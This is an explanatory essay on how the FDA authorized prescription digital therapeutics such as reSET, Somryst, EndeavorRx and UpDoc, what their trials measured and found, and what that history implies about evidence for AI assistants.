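# What the history of prescription digital therapeutics teaches about evidence for AI tools

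## What prescription digital therapeutics were, and why they bear on AI assistants

Prescription digital therapeutics are computer programs, mostly phone apps, that treat a disease and that patients can get only through a clinician. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began authorizing them for sale in 2017. Their makers hoped to sell software much as drug companies sell pills, at prices that insurers would pay. Many of the products had been tested in randomized trials, but few secured steady payment, and the company that had led the field went bankrupt in 2023.

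That company was Pear Therapeutics, of Boston. Its first product, reSET, was a twelve-week course for adults already in outpatient treatment for substance use disorder, or addiction to alcohol or other drugs. It was not for people whose main problem was opioids, or alcohol alone. The app delivered cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking treatment that aims to change how people think and act. The FDA's summary of its decision, reproduced by the consultancy Innolitics, describes 61 lessons of ten to twenty minutes each, with patients meant to complete four a week. In one lesson, the patient identified what had come just before their last drug use, such as a party or a certain friend. Most lessons were followed by a quiz. Questions the patient got wrong came back, and the patient had to answer each one correctly three times to finish. Finishing earned a spin of a wheel for virtual rewards,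 which the clinic could convert into real ones. The app also asked about drug use and cravings every four days.

PsychiatryOnline's *FDA Clears First Prescription-Based ‘Digital Therapeutic’* (2017) reports that the doctor prescribed 90 days of access to reSET as a code, which the patient typed in after downloading the app. The doctor could then follow the patient's lessons, cravings and reported drug use on a desktop dashboard, and could enter urine test results and attendance. Patients also continued ordinary treatment, because the FDA had authorized reSET only as an addition to it.

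Each insurer decided whether to pay, and their decisions differed. MassHealth, the Massachusetts Medicaid programme for people on low incomes, announced in *The Prescriber e-Letter* (2021) that it would cover reSET with no copayment or advance approval. In contrast, AmeriHealth's *Prescription Digital Therapeutics and Mobile-Based Health Management Applications* lists reSET with more than thirty other FDA-authorized programs that the private insurer considers experimental and does not cover. In early 2022, Pear Therapeutics explained its sales to investors with a round-number example in which doctors wrote 100 prescriptions, patients filled 50 and insurers paid for 25.

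### Treatment, wellness and diagnosis

A digital therapeutic is software that itself delivers a treatment for a disease or disorder. Some definitions are narrower. The Digital Therapeutics Alliance's *International Organization for Standardization (ISO) Digital Therapeutic Definition* (2023), a fact sheet in which the trade group adopted the standards body's wording, reserves the term for software with a "demonstrable positive therapeutic impact" on the patient's health. Using the term this way assumes the benefit that a trial is supposed to test, so the broader definition is safer when the evidence is in dispute.

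A prescription digital therapeutic is a software-based treatment that a regulator has authorized and a clinician must prescribe. The *Access to Prescription Digital Therapeutics Act of 2025*, a U.S. House bill to make Medicare pay for such products, sets four conditions: the FDA has cleared or approved the product; its authorized use is to prevent, manage or treat a disease; it does so mainly through software; and it is sold on prescription.

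The category still has no clear boundaries. Pear's chief executive, Corey McCann, told PsychiatryOnline that reSET was the first software the FDA had cleared to treat any disease. But Patel and Butte (2020), in *Characteristics and challenges of the clinical pipeline of digital therapeutics*, date the authorization of BlueStar, a diabetes app, to 2010. Phan, Mitragotri and Zhao (2023), in *Digital therapeutics in the clinic*, counted 23 products by December 2022, including three apps that had only emergency permission during the COVID-19 pandemic and a blood glucose meter that works with a phone.

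Wellness apps differ from digital therapeutics mainly in what their makers say they are for. The FDA's guidance *General Wellness* (2026) counts a claim to help people manage stress as a wellness claim, but not a claim to help treat an anxiety disorder. An app that tracks sleep, work and exercise may mention anxiety if its maker claims only that a healthy lifestyle may help people live well with the condition. The FDA also looks at a product's interface and functions, so careful wording is not always enough to make it a wellness product. The agency does not check whether low-risk wellness products work, and it warns that wellness status is not evidence that they do.

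Diagnostic software informs clinicians but does not treat patients. Canvas Dx, for example, helps doctors diagnose autism in young children. A developer can test such a program by comparing its answers with those of specialists, without following patients afterwards. AmeriHealth's reviewers acknowledged a study in which Canvas Dx outperformed conventional screening tools, but still judged the evidence insufficient, partly because nobody had shown that using it improved children's outcomes. AI tools can likewise give correct answers without improving outcomes.

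### Trials and benchmarks

In a randomized trial, researchers randomly assign participants to either the product or a control group. The control group may get usual care, a place on a waiting list, or a sham app that looks like the treatment but lacks its supposed active part. Because the assignment is random, the groups should differ at the start only by chance, so a large difference at the end is good evidence that the product caused it.

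Before a trial starts, researchers choose a primary endpoint, the measure on which they will judge the trial. Otherwise, they could measure twenty things and report only the one that came out well. At the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, about one in twenty comparisons will look like a success even if the product does nothing. Some trials have more than one primary endpoint. The 507-person trial behind reSET had two, abstinence in the last four weeks and time until the patient dropped out of treatment.

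Researchers often convert results from different scales into an effect size, written *d*, so that they can compare them. It is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. If depression scores average 12 in the app group and 15 in the control group, with a standard deviation of 6, then *d* = (15 − 12) / 6 = 0.5. By a common convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, though a small effect from a cheap product can still be worthwhile.

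The intention-to-treat effect compares everyone assigned to the product with everyone assigned to the control, whether or not they used it. Suppose 40 of the 100 people assigned to an app use it, and it improves a symptom score by 5 points in those who do. If the other 60 gain nothing, the intention-to-treat effect is 0.4 × 5 = 2 points. The 2-point figure is closer to what a payer (an insurer, employer or public programme that decides whether to pay for a treatment) gets by offering the app to everybody, though the 5-point figure may interest a patient who is sure to keep using it. Comparing only the 40 users with the control group would not reliably recover the 5-point effect, because people who stick with an app may be people who would have improved anyway.

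AI developers mostly publish a different kind of evidence, scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks such as medical exam questions. The scores don't measure what happens to real users. Developers use them to compare large language models, programs that have learned from a vast body of text to predict what comes next and then been trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. An AI assistant is a product built on such a model. Benchmarks are very practical because a developer can run one in hours on every new version of a model and test rival models on the same tasks. An outcome trial, a randomized trial that measures what happens to people, usually takes months or years, and the version it tested may be off the market by the time the results appear.

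### From reSET to the first cleared language model

- 14 September 2017: The FDA (2017) authorized reSET, the first mobile app it had allowed on the market to help treat substance use disorders.
- 10 December 2018: The FDA cleared reSET-O, Pear's version for patients taking medication for opioid addiction.
- March 2020: The FDA cleared Somryst, Pear's app for chronic insomnia.
- June 2020: Akili Interactive announced the clearance of EndeavorRx, a video game for children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The same month Proteus Digital Health, which put sensors in pills to track whether patients took them, filed for bankruptcy. Tai, Goh and colleagues (2023), in *Pear Therapeutics’ Failure*, count it among the early entrants to the field.
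- December 2021: Pear joined the stock market by merging with a special-purpose acquisition company, a listed shell that exists to buy a private firm, as Healthcare Dive reported.
- April 2023: Pear filed for bankruptcy after trouble getting insurers to pay, according to Axios. Another company, PursueCare, now offers reSET.
- June 2023: Akili, by then also a listed company, launched EndeavorOTC, a version of its game that adults could buy without a prescription.
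- March and August 2024: The FDA cleared Rejoyn, the drug company Otsuka's app for depression, and then Sleepio, an insomnia program from Big Health.
- 23 December 2025: The FDA cleared UpDoc, which helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. The maker bills it as the first cleared software in which patients talk to a large language model. It announced the product only on 25 June 2026, as the first health systems were starting to use it, according to Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026).
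- 30 July 2026: The FDA cleared Motivista, for the negative symptoms of schizophrenia, such as loss of motivation, according to Moen (2026), in *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*, a status tracker on an app maker's website.
- August 2026: The FDA asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices built on generative AI, the kind that composes text or images. It had received hundreds by early November, as Reuter reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026).

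### Where the comparison holds, and where it fails

This history bears on what evidence a deployed AI assistant should have and whether benchmarks can substitute for outcome trials.

Digital therapeutics are a useful precedent for AI assistants because both are software that can help only by changing what people do. reSET put words and exercises on a screen, and any benefit depended on what the patient did next. The same is true of an assistant that explains algebra or suggests how to handle a quarrel. Inspecting such software is therefore not enough to determine whether it helps. How much people use it can also vary widely. In a trial of BlueStar that AmeriHealth's reviewers describe, participants logged in on a median of 36 days over 14 weeks at one site and 9 days at another.

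Both kinds of product also change after testing. Patel and Butte point out that developers can update a digital therapeutic often after the FDA has cleared it, which a drug company cannot do with a pill. reSET changed even before it went on sale, since patients in the trial used a desktop version and the FDA authorized a mobile one. The same problem is worse for AI assistants because their developers replace the underlying model, which can alter every answer the product gives.

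Prescription digital therapeutics and AI assistants also pose a similar problem for the organizations that pay for them. FDA authorization did not oblige any insurer to pay, and Tai and colleagues describe insurers who asked for further evidence on how the app compared with other mental health care and whether it would save money. A hospital, school or employer choosing an AI assistant has the developer's test scores and must guess what they mean for its own patients, pupils or staff.

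The comparison is much weaker on scope. reSET had one use, one group of patients and a fixed set of lessons, so researchers could choose endpoints that nearly everyone would accept as relevant. A general assistant may draft a letter, check a contract and discuss a rash in the same hour. No single endpoint covers all these uses, and a good result for one is little evidence of a good result for another. DHInsights, a digital health publication, quotes the FDA as warning that methods made for software with bounded inputs and fixed outputs may not suit generative AI. UpDoc's developers avoided most of this difficulty by keeping the product narrow. According to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, a fixed algorithm calculates the insulin dose under a plan set by the patient's own doctor, and the language model only handles the conversation. The FDA cleared UpDoc in the same category as drug dose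 calculators. UpDoc is therefore closer to reSET than to a general chatbot, and its clearance is weak evidence about how to judge one.

Access differs at least as much. Doctors wrote a little over 14,000 prescriptions for Pear's three products in 2021. Hundreds of millions of people use AI assistants, many of them free of charge, without a clinician to decide whether the product suits them or monitor how they do. A harm that affects one user in 100,000 would probably never have appeared among Pear's patients, but among 300 million users it would affect 3,000. Free access also makes trials harder in one respect, because people in the control group can open an assistant on their own phones.

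Requiring a prescription also limited the apps' reach. A critic quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *First Prescription App for Substance Abuse Approved by FDA* objected that it threw away the main advantage of health apps, which is that they can reach millions of people cheaply. AI assistants already have that reach, which is a reason to be cautious about drawing commercial lessons from Pear. Its difficulty in getting products to patients and getting them paid for may have little bearing on assistants that people seek out for themselves. The lessons about evidence depend less on how the product reaches its users.

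They apply most directly where people use an assistant as a therapist. Steptoe notes that therapy and companionship came first in Harvard Business Review's 2025 ranking of uses of generative AI, though such a ranking is a rough guide to actual use. By Moen's count, the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices held 1,614 authorizations in September 2026, and none was for a generative AI product for a mental health condition.

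## How the FDA authorized the software, and what evidence that required

Under US law, a program sold to treat a disease is a medical device, as a pacemaker is. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and a company with a new product usually reaches the market by one of three routes.

Premarket approval is the route for class III devices, which carry the most risk. The company must show that the device is safe and effective, normally with clinical trials.

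De Novo classification is for a device of low or moderate risk that has no similar device on the market. The company must give the FDA enough evidence for a "reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness", the standard the FDA (2024) cited in its order on the category created for Akili's video game. If the FDA is satisfied, it creates a new category of device and writes rules, called special controls, for every product that later joins it.

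The 510(k) route is for a device that resembles one already on sale, called its predicate. The company has to show "substantial equivalence", meaning that the new device has the same intended use as the predicate and that any differences in technology raise no new kinds of questions about safety or effectiveness. Albitar, Ulisse and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Mental Health*, point out that a 510(k) clearance does not necessarily require direct evidence that the device works, and they advise clinicians to read authorization as permission to sell. All 16 psychiatric products in their review reached the market by De Novo or 510(k), so premarket approval matters little for prescribed apps.

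### reSET opens a category

Pear filed its De Novo request for reSET in May 2016, and the FDA granted it 16 months later. FDA reviewers listed three risks: the treatment might not work and the patient might get worse, the software might fail, and someone might use it incorrectly. They wanted clinical data to address the first risk, and Pear supplied the 507-person trial that the National Institute on Drug Abuse had sponsored.

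The trial differed from the product in ways that the reviewers had to account for or write into the label. According to the decision summary on Innolitics' site, they accepted a side-by-side comparison of the desktop and mobile versions as evidence that the mobile version would probably work just as well. Most patients had used the program at their clinic, where contact with staff might have helped them. The reviewers addressed this concern with a separate analysis, in which patients who had used the program elsewhere still did better than the control group.

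Patients using reSET could earn vouchers for finishing lessons and passing drug tests. Some vouchers carried only a message of congratulation, and others bought prizes that were typically worth about $1 and rarely as much as $100. The control group got no vouchers, so the trial could not separate the effect of the lessons from the effect of the rewards. The FDA therefore authorized reSET only for use with a reward system and stated that nobody had evaluated it without one. The FDA also excluded people whose main drug was an opioid, because in the trial they did worse with reSET than without it.

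The FDA concluded from this evidence that the probable benefits outweighed the probable risks. It could reach that conclusion despite considerable doubt about why the treatment worked, and the reviewers acknowledged most of that doubt.

The decision created a class II category, "computerized behavioral therapy device for psychiatric disorders". Its special controls have three parts:

- The maker must provide clinical data that describe a validated model of therapy for the disorder, and must validate that model as the device delivers it.
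- The maker must document and test the software in detail.
- The label must warn that the product is not a stand-alone therapy and does not replace medication, and the doctor's version must summarize the clinical testing.

The FDA tailors special controls to the device. For the category that began with Akili's game, slides from the FDA (2025) list seizures, screen addiction and worse sleep among the risks, and clinical testing among the ways to address them.

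### Somryst follows by equivalence

The FDA received the 510(k) application for Somryst, Pear's nine-week insomnia app, in June 2019 and cleared the app in March 2020. Somryst did not need a new category because reSET served as its predicate.

The FDA accepted Pear's argument that its insomnia app was equivalent to an addiction app. The argument, in the summary that Innolitics reproduces, depended on a distinction between intended use and indications for use. Both apps were intended to deliver computerized behavioural therapy for a psychiatric disorder. Pear argued that the particular disorder was only the indication, so changing it did not create a new intended use. Both products also consisted of a phone app with text, video and audio lessons and a dashboard for the clinician.

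Equivalence to reSET meant that Somryst belonged in the same category and that the FDA could control its risks in the same way. It did not show that Somryst helps people sleep, which could not be inferred from reSET's effect on drug use. The evidence for that came from two randomized trials of SHUTi, a browser version of the same insomnia course, with 1,149 and 303 participants. The control groups also used a website, which gave health information or general advice on sleep. Pear supplied the trials because reSET's special controls require clinical data for each product. Somryst therefore came to the FDA with more trial evidence than reSET had, although it took a route that is meant to require less.

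Other companies then used both products as predicates. *Decoding FDA Labeling of Prescription Digital Therapeutics* (Lakhan, 2025) traced the predicates of 13 software-only prescription products. (Lakhan works for Click Therapeutics, which makes one of them.) Eight had come through 510(k) and five through De Novo. reSET was the predicate for Somryst, Pear's opioid app reSET-O and Otsuka's depression app Rejoyn. Somryst was the predicate for SleepioRx, the anxiety app DaylightRx and MamaLift Plus, an app for postpartum depression. MamaLift Plus's predicates therefore lead back in two steps to reSET, which was tested in people with addictions. Because the special controls apply at every step, this is less alarming than it would be if equivalence were the only requirement.

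The 510(k) route could also be slow. The FDA took 517 days to review DaylightRx, but 29 days to review Parallel, an app for irritable bowel syndrome whose predicate was its own earlier web version.

Lakhan also compared what the FDA allowed each maker to claim. The agency authorized reSET-O only to keep patients in outpatient treatment longer. It authorized EndeavorRx, Akili's game, to improve attention in children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), but not to treat the disorder itself. A doctor who knows only that the FDA authorized an app "for ADHD" could easily assume that it was authorized to treat the disorder.

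### How many products had trials behind them

Amyx, Alebouyeh and colleagues (2026) give the fullest count in *Mapping the evidence supporting FDA-authorized digital therapeutics, before and after authorization*. They identified 45 digital therapeutics on which the FDA had made a decision between 2019 and 2022, and traced each back to its first authorization. They then searched PubMed, a trial registry, the products' websites and FDA documents, and found 436 studies of these products. The median product had seven studies, one had 73, and five had none.

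Of the 45 products, 21 (46.7%) had a pivotal trial, the main trial offered as proof that a product works for its stated use. The results of that trial were public before first authorization for only nine products (20%). For 24 products (53.3%), no results from any study were public by then, so doctors and insurers had no study results to check.

The FDA may still have had evidence to review, because companies can submit data that they never publish. Amyx and colleagues cite earlier research in which between 20% and 51% of the studies mentioned in FDA documents were unpublished. They could not tell which products without public evidence were untested and which had been tested in unpublished studies.

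The authorization route appeared to make a large difference to whether a product had a pivotal trial. Of the 32 products first authorized by 510(k), 21 (65.6%) had no pivotal trial, compared with 3 of the 13 (23.1%) first authorized by De Novo or premarket approval.

Most of the 45 products were not much like reSET. Thirty-two combined software with hardware, such as a cuff worn on the leg, and only eight were software alone. The most common target was muscle and joint problems. When Amyx and colleagues split the products by hardware instead of by route, they got exactly the same percentages. Of the combined products, 65.6% had no pivotal trial, compared with 23.1% of the 13 that were software alone or software that could connect to other devices. Their figures therefore cannot show whether the 510(k) route or the hardware explains the gap. For apps like the ones in this history, the software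 group is probably the better guide, and 10 of its 13 products had a pivotal trial.

### What stays outside device law

These requirements apply only to devices. Under US law, a product is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. The FDA judges intent mostly by what the maker claims in labels, advertisements and other statements, and much less by how customers use the product. A company that sells a general-purpose AI assistant and never claims that it treats anything will ordinarily stay outside device law, even if many users ask it about their depression.

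The wellness exemption puts more products outside device law: low-risk ones that claim only to support healthy living. The FDA replaced the 2019 version of this policy on 6 January 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents*. On the same day it revised its guidance on software that supports clinicians' decisions. Some of that software is also outside device law if the clinician can check the reasoning behind a recommendation. In *What FDA Guidance Means For The Future Of Health Software*, the lawyers Danzis and Dworkin (2026) judged the revisions more measured than some people had expected.

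Most generative AI tools on the market avoid functions that would bring them under the FDA's device rules, according to Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who spoke to MedTech Dive. For example, the glucose sensor company Dexcom added a generative AI feature in 2024 that gives users personal wellness recommendations based on their own data. Dexcom said it did not have to submit the feature to the FDA first.

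As a result, the FDA reviewed narrow products with few users, such as Pear's, but not the products that most people use. According to Steptoe, OpenAI disclosed in October 2025 that more than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide. Pear needed clinical data to sell an app that teaches people with insomnia to restrict their time in bed, but a developer needs none to offer an assistant that can explain the same technique.

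There is a reasonable case for judging products by their makers' claims. If use by the public were enough to make something a device, search engines and self-help books would be devices too, and no company could know in advance which rules applied to it. But the rule also discourages developers from gathering evidence. A developer that ran a trial and used the result to advertise its assistant as a treatment for depression would bring the assistant under FDA review, which it could have avoided by making no such claim.

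State governments and courts have acted where the FDA has not. Steptoe reports that Illinois banned therapy provided by AI in August 2025 and Rhode Island followed in June 2026, and that a court in San Francisco is handling about a dozen lawsuits over ChatGPT's role in suicides and other mental health harms. Bans and lawsuits may prevent or punish harm, but they don't require a developer to find out whether its assistant helps anyone.

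### Lighter review

The FDA has experimented with asking for less before a product goes on sale. In April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, it announced that it would not object if companies distributed software for psychiatric disorders without a 510(k), provided that the product did not create undue risk. Akili used the policy to release EndeavorRx about two months before the FDA authorized it. The policy lapsed in November 2023, after the emergency had ended, and companies that wanted to keep selling such products as treatments then needed ordinary authorization. The waiver increased access at a time when patients could not easily see a therapist. It did not oblige companies to measure whether patients got better, so it produced much less evidence than it might have. (A newer pilot, TEMPO, allows early access but has companies collect data.)

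The more ambitious Software Precertification pilot, or Pre-Cert, began in 2017 with nine companies, including Apple, Fitbit and Pear. Under the plan, the FDA would assess the developer instead of each product. A company with a good record of building, testing and monitoring software could then market lower-risk products after a shorter review, or none, and would track how they performed in use. This would have suited software that changes every few weeks. But the law requires the FDA to judge individual devices, and the agency closed Pre-Cert in September 2022, concluding that this approach would need new legislation. Amyx and colleagues note that most digital therapeutics still go through the same routes as other devices.

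Pre-Cert also had a weakness that new legislation would not have fixed. Good engineering makes a program more likely to work as designed, but a careful company can still make a well-built app around a therapy that doesn't help patients.

The FDA is considering a "competency-based assessment" for generative AI, according to MedTech Dive's report on the agency's August 2026 discussion paper. The idea is inspired by the exams, supervision and public reporting that doctors face. Because a generative product may have too many possible inputs and outputs to test, the FDA is looking at benchmarks as part of the review before sale. It is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty at that stage and rely more on monitoring afterwards.

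The evidence the FDA requires for apps that drug companies distribute with their own prescription medicines depends on what the company claims. The FDA published a draft policy in September 2023, five years after first asking for comments, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *FDA Issues New Draft Guidance on Regulatory Considerations*. The FDA (2026) issued the final version on 20 October 2026. An app that works with a connected device, such as an asthma inhaler, should generally appear in the drug's official prescribing information. A stand-alone app, such as a symptom tracker or a coaching tool, should appear there only if the company can show that the app is essential to using the drug safely and effectively or has a meaningful clinical benefit. In most other cases, the FDA will treat what the app displays as promotional material.

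This arrangement is sensible because it gives a company that wants doctors to read about its app in the prescribing information a reason to test it. But it covers only software from drug companies, so it doesn't protect a patient who asks a general AI assistant about the same medicine.

### UpDoc: a language model around a fixed calculator

UpDoc, the insulin app (K253281 in the FDA's records), is the nearest the agency has come to authorizing an AI assistant. It works in four steps:

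1. The doctor enters a treatment plan: the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose targets and the rules for adjusting the dose.
2. The patient reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and insulin taken, by typing, chatting or speaking. This conversation is the language model's job.
3. A fixed algorithm applies the doctor's rules to the data and calculates the next dose.
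4. The app gives the patient the instruction, again by voice or chat if they like.

Unless the doctor decides otherwise, a single adjustment can change the dose by at most 20%, so a patient on 20 units could move only to a dose between 16 and 24 units. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan does not cover, the app locks and tells them to seek medical attention.

The company did not run a clinical trial for the clearance. The FDA's summary (2025) states that "no clinical testing was performed", and lists tests of the software, its cybersecurity and its usability. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the usability studies included adults with type 2 diabetes and varying experience with technology, as well as the clinicians who would set up their plans. The FDA concluded that both groups could use the app without errors that would endanger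 patients. It also cleared a plan for certain later changes, provided the dosing logic stays fixed.

UpDoc needed less evidence than Somryst because its predicate was d-Nav, an insulin calculator into which patients type their readings. UpDoc and d-Nav belong to a category that the FDA named after calculators of lung function. Innolitics observes that the regulation for this category has no detailed list of special controls like those for newer categories. Its rules do not require clinical data, unlike the rules for Somryst's category. A developer that can choose between predicates can therefore influence how much evidence it must provide.

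In UpDoc's case the lighter requirement is defensible. Doctors already adjust insulin by simple rules, and engineers can check a fixed algorithm against every rule it is meant to follow. But the algorithm can still produce the wrong dose if it receives the wrong numbers. Suppose a patient says, "It was 180 last night and 110 this morning," and the language model records 180 as the morning reading. The algorithm could then correctly calculate a dose increase that the patient does not need. Innolitics identifies extracting the right facts and passing them on as the main risk of such a design. The FDA's public documents give no error rate for this step.

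They mention voice and chat interfaces but not a language model. The company describes UpDoc as the first cleared product of its kind, but a spokesperson for the US health department later told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorized any device enabled by generative AI. The agency may consider UpDoc a dose calculator because the language model does not decide the dose, but it has not explained the discrepancy.

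UpDoc's background includes a randomized trial at Stanford, published in December 2023, of a voice assistant that helped people with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. The trial ended in December 2022, more than a year before UpDoc publicly described a product that used GPT-4 and other language models. It is evidence for the general idea of adjusting insulin by conversation, but it cannot show how accurately the current models record what patients say.

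## What the main trials measured and found

Doctors had to look at the trials behind an authorized product to learn how much it helped. Those trials were fairly large for this field. Amyx and colleagues found that the median pivotal trial of a digital therapeutic had 188 participants, and only reSET-O, of the products covered here, relied on a smaller one. The researchers' choice of what to measure usually raises harder questions than the size of the trial.

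A 95% confidence interval is the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, so a wide interval means the trial's estimate is imprecise. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the product had no effect. A result is usually called statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05, or 5%.

### reSET: more abstinence, with vouchers on one side only

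Both of Pear's addiction apps were based on a web program called the Therapeutic Education System. In the reSET trial, 507 adults who had recently started outpatient treatment received twelve weeks of care. The control group had the clinic's usual group or individual therapy, about four to six hours a week. The other group replaced two of those hours with the web program. Pear later sold reSET as an addition to outpatient care, so in this respect the trial tested the program under harder conditions than ordinary use.

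Patients gave urine samples twice a week. The researchers counted a half-week as abstinent only if the patient reported no drug use or heavy drinking and the urine test was consistent with that report. In the analysis for the FDA, missing results counted as failures. According to the agency's summary on Innolitics' site, the estimated abstinence rate in the last four weeks was 29.7% with the program and 16.0% without it. The odds of abstinence (the chance of abstaining divided by the chance of not abstaining) were 2.22 times as high with the program (95% confidence interval 1.24 to 3.99).

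Campbell and colleagues (2014), in *Internet-Delivered Treatment for Substance Abuse*, had reported a smaller odds ratio from the same 507 people, 1.62 (1.12 to 2.35). Their statistical model adjusted for the clinic, the patient's main drug and whether the patient was abstinent at the start. Both analyses favour the program, but the size of the apparent benefit depends on the choice of model. The journal printed a *Correction* (2014) because the article had misdescribed the rule for counting a patient as abstinent.

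More than half of the patients were already abstinent when they entered the trial. Among those who were not, 10.1% were abstinent at the end with the program, against 3.0% without it. That is a large relative gain, but about nine in ten of these patients were still using drugs or drinking heavily. Among patients who started abstinent, the rates were 54.1% and 40.9%, a difference that could have been due to chance (p = 0.096). The FDA still listed this difference among the program's probable benefits.

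But among the 108 patients who mainly used opioids, abstinence was lower with the program (5.7%) than without it (15.9%). Among the other 399, it was 40.3% with the program and 17.6% without it. That gap probably overstates the benefit, because dropping the group that did worst will improve almost any result. The apparent harm to opioid users may have been due to chance, since the researchers looked at five types of drug separately and the opioid result only just reached significance (p = 0.04). For alcohol, cocaine, marijuana and other stimulants, abstinence was 12 to 22 percentage points higher with the program, though none of these differences was significant alone.

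The second primary endpoint was time until the patient dropped out of treatment. In the program group, 27.8% dropped out, compared with 36.5% of the control group (p = 0.03). Patients used an average of 36.6 of the program's 62 modules, according to *Online Intervention as Strategy to Reach Men*, a paper on another web program.

Only the program group could earn vouchers, so the trial tested the lessons and rewards together. The combination seems to have helped some people stay abstinent for the last month of treatment, though the researchers and patients knew who was in which group. It is unknown how long the benefit lasted after the twelve weeks.

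### reSET-O: the claim moved to the endpoint that worked

The reSET-O trial, by Christensen and colleagues (2014), addressed the voucher problem by giving vouchers to both groups. All 170 patients had opioid dependence and received buprenorphine, a medicine that reduces craving and withdrawal. One group also received the web program. Vouchers alone therefore could not explain a difference between the groups, though the trial was again unblinded.

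According to the FDA's summary for reSET-O, which Innolitics reproduces, the primary outcome was the longest unbroken period without opioids or cocaine. The summary reports no benefit on that measure and states that Pear had not established a clinically significant effect on abstinence. It also reports that 17.6% of the program group dropped out within twelve weeks, compared with 31.6% of the control group (p = 0.02), or about one fewer dropout for every seven patients given the program.

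Christensen and colleagues' own account is more favourable. They listed three primary outcomes: longest abstinence, total abstinence and days in treatment. Patients with the program averaged 9.7 more total days of abstinence than the control group (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 17.2), and their risk of dropping out at any given time was about half as high (hazard ratio 0.47, 0.26 to 0.85). Testing three primary outcomes gives three chances of a lucky result, so these findings deserve somewhat less weight than they would if the trial had only one.

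These results probably explain why the FDA authorized reSET-O only for keeping patients in treatment. That helps patients because those who stay can keep receiving buprenorphine. But it is a weaker claim than saying the app reduces drug use, and the company had only one small trial to support it. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER 2020), which assesses whether treatments are worth their price, asked an independent panel whether the evidence showed that reSET-O had a net health benefit. The panel found the evidence inadequate.

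Patients in the trial also had far more contact with staff than many patients who get buprenorphine from an ordinary doctor's office. They came in three times a week to take the drug and give urine samples, and they saw a clinician every other week. The app might help patients with less contact more, because they have less support to begin with, or it might help them less, because nobody is there to remind them to use it.

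### Somryst: a large effect on insomnia, as patients reported it

Of Pear's three products, Somryst has the strongest evidence. Researchers tested its browser version, SHUTi, whose six units taught patients habits such as restricting their time in bed and using the bed only for sleep. Both trials used the Insomnia Severity Index, a seven-question scale scored from 0 to 28, where higher scores mean worse insomnia.

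*Effect of a Web-Based Cognitive Behavior Therapy for Insomnia Intervention* (Ritterband et al., 2017) randomly assigned 303 adults with chronic insomnia to SHUTi or to a website that taught them about sleep. It measured insomnia severity (by questionnaire), time taken to fall asleep and time awake during the night at nine weeks, six months and one year. SHUTi did better on all three measures (p < 0.001 for severity), and its users kept their gains for the full year. At one year, 57% of them no longer had insomnia by the questionnaire's cut-off.

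The paper also gives an effect size of 2.32 for insomnia severity at one year, comparing the SHUTi group with itself before treatment. An effect that large would be extraordinary for any psychological treatment. But the control group improved too, and some of the SHUTi group's improvement would have happened anyway, because insomnia comes and goes and people tend to join a trial when theirs is bad.

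The larger trial, GoodNight, allows a fairer comparison. In the FDA's summary, reproduced by Innolitics, the average severity score fell over nine weeks by 8.61 points among the 574 people assigned to SHUTi and by 2.87 points among the 575 assigned to a general health website. The difference between the groups shrank from 5.7 points at nine weeks to 4.3 points at six months, mostly because the control group continued to improve. GoodNight was designed mainly to test whether treating insomnia would prevent depression, and fewer than half of the participants completed the six-month follow-up. Even so, two trials by different teams found similar benefits, and most digital therapeutics don't have that much evidence.

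Patients reported all of these measures themselves, in questionnaires and sleep diaries. Self-report suits insomnia fairly well, because the complaint is largely about how people feel they sleep. But patients' expectations could still affect their answers, especially if they could tell that a health website was not the real treatment.

Pear turned SHUTi into a phone app, Somryst. Amyx and colleagues calculate that the 303-person trial dated from eight and a half years before the FDA cleared the app. Pear also paid for an analysis that combined many separate trials to compare SHUTi with sleeping pills and face-to-face therapy. It found that SHUTi was the most likely to be the most effective. Albitar and colleagues point out that three of the analysis's six authors worked for Pear and that the trials it combined used different designs and control groups. Ranking first in such an analysis is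 much weaker evidence than beating face-to-face therapy in a trial.

### EndeavorRx: better on the test, no better at home

EndeavorRx, Akili's video game for children with ADHD, led to the sharpest dispute about endpoints. The child tilts a tablet to steer a character along a course while tapping some targets and ignoring others. The software adjusts the difficulty to the child's performance. Akili theorized that practicing both tasks at once would strengthen the child's attention in general.

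Kollins and colleagues (2020) tested the game in STARS-ADHD, a trial funded by Akili and published in The Lancet Digital Health. They randomly assigned 348 children aged 8 to 12, none of whom took ADHD medication during the trial, to EndeavorRx (180) or a word game (168). Both groups were to play for 25 minutes a day, five days a week, for four weeks. The word game was a demanding control because it also gave children a new tablet game and a daily routine.

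The primary endpoint was the Attention Performance Index, a score on the Test of Variables of Attention (TOVA). During the test, a child watches a screen for about twenty minutes and presses a button when a square appears near the top, but not when it appears near the bottom. The index adds together three results: how fast the child responds, how much that speed varies, and how well the child tells the two positions apart. Each result is scored relative to other children of the same age and sex. Only children who scored well below average could enter the trial.

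The average score rose by 0.93 points in the EndeavorRx group and by 0.03 in the word-game group. The estimated typical difference was 0.88 points (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 1.49, p = 0.006), so the trial met its primary endpoint. Changes varied widely between children, with a standard deviation of about 3.15 in each group, so the effect size was small, at about (0.93 − 0.03) / 3.15 = 0.29. A randomly chosen child from the EndeavorRx group would have improved more than a randomly chosen child from the word-game group about 58% of the time.

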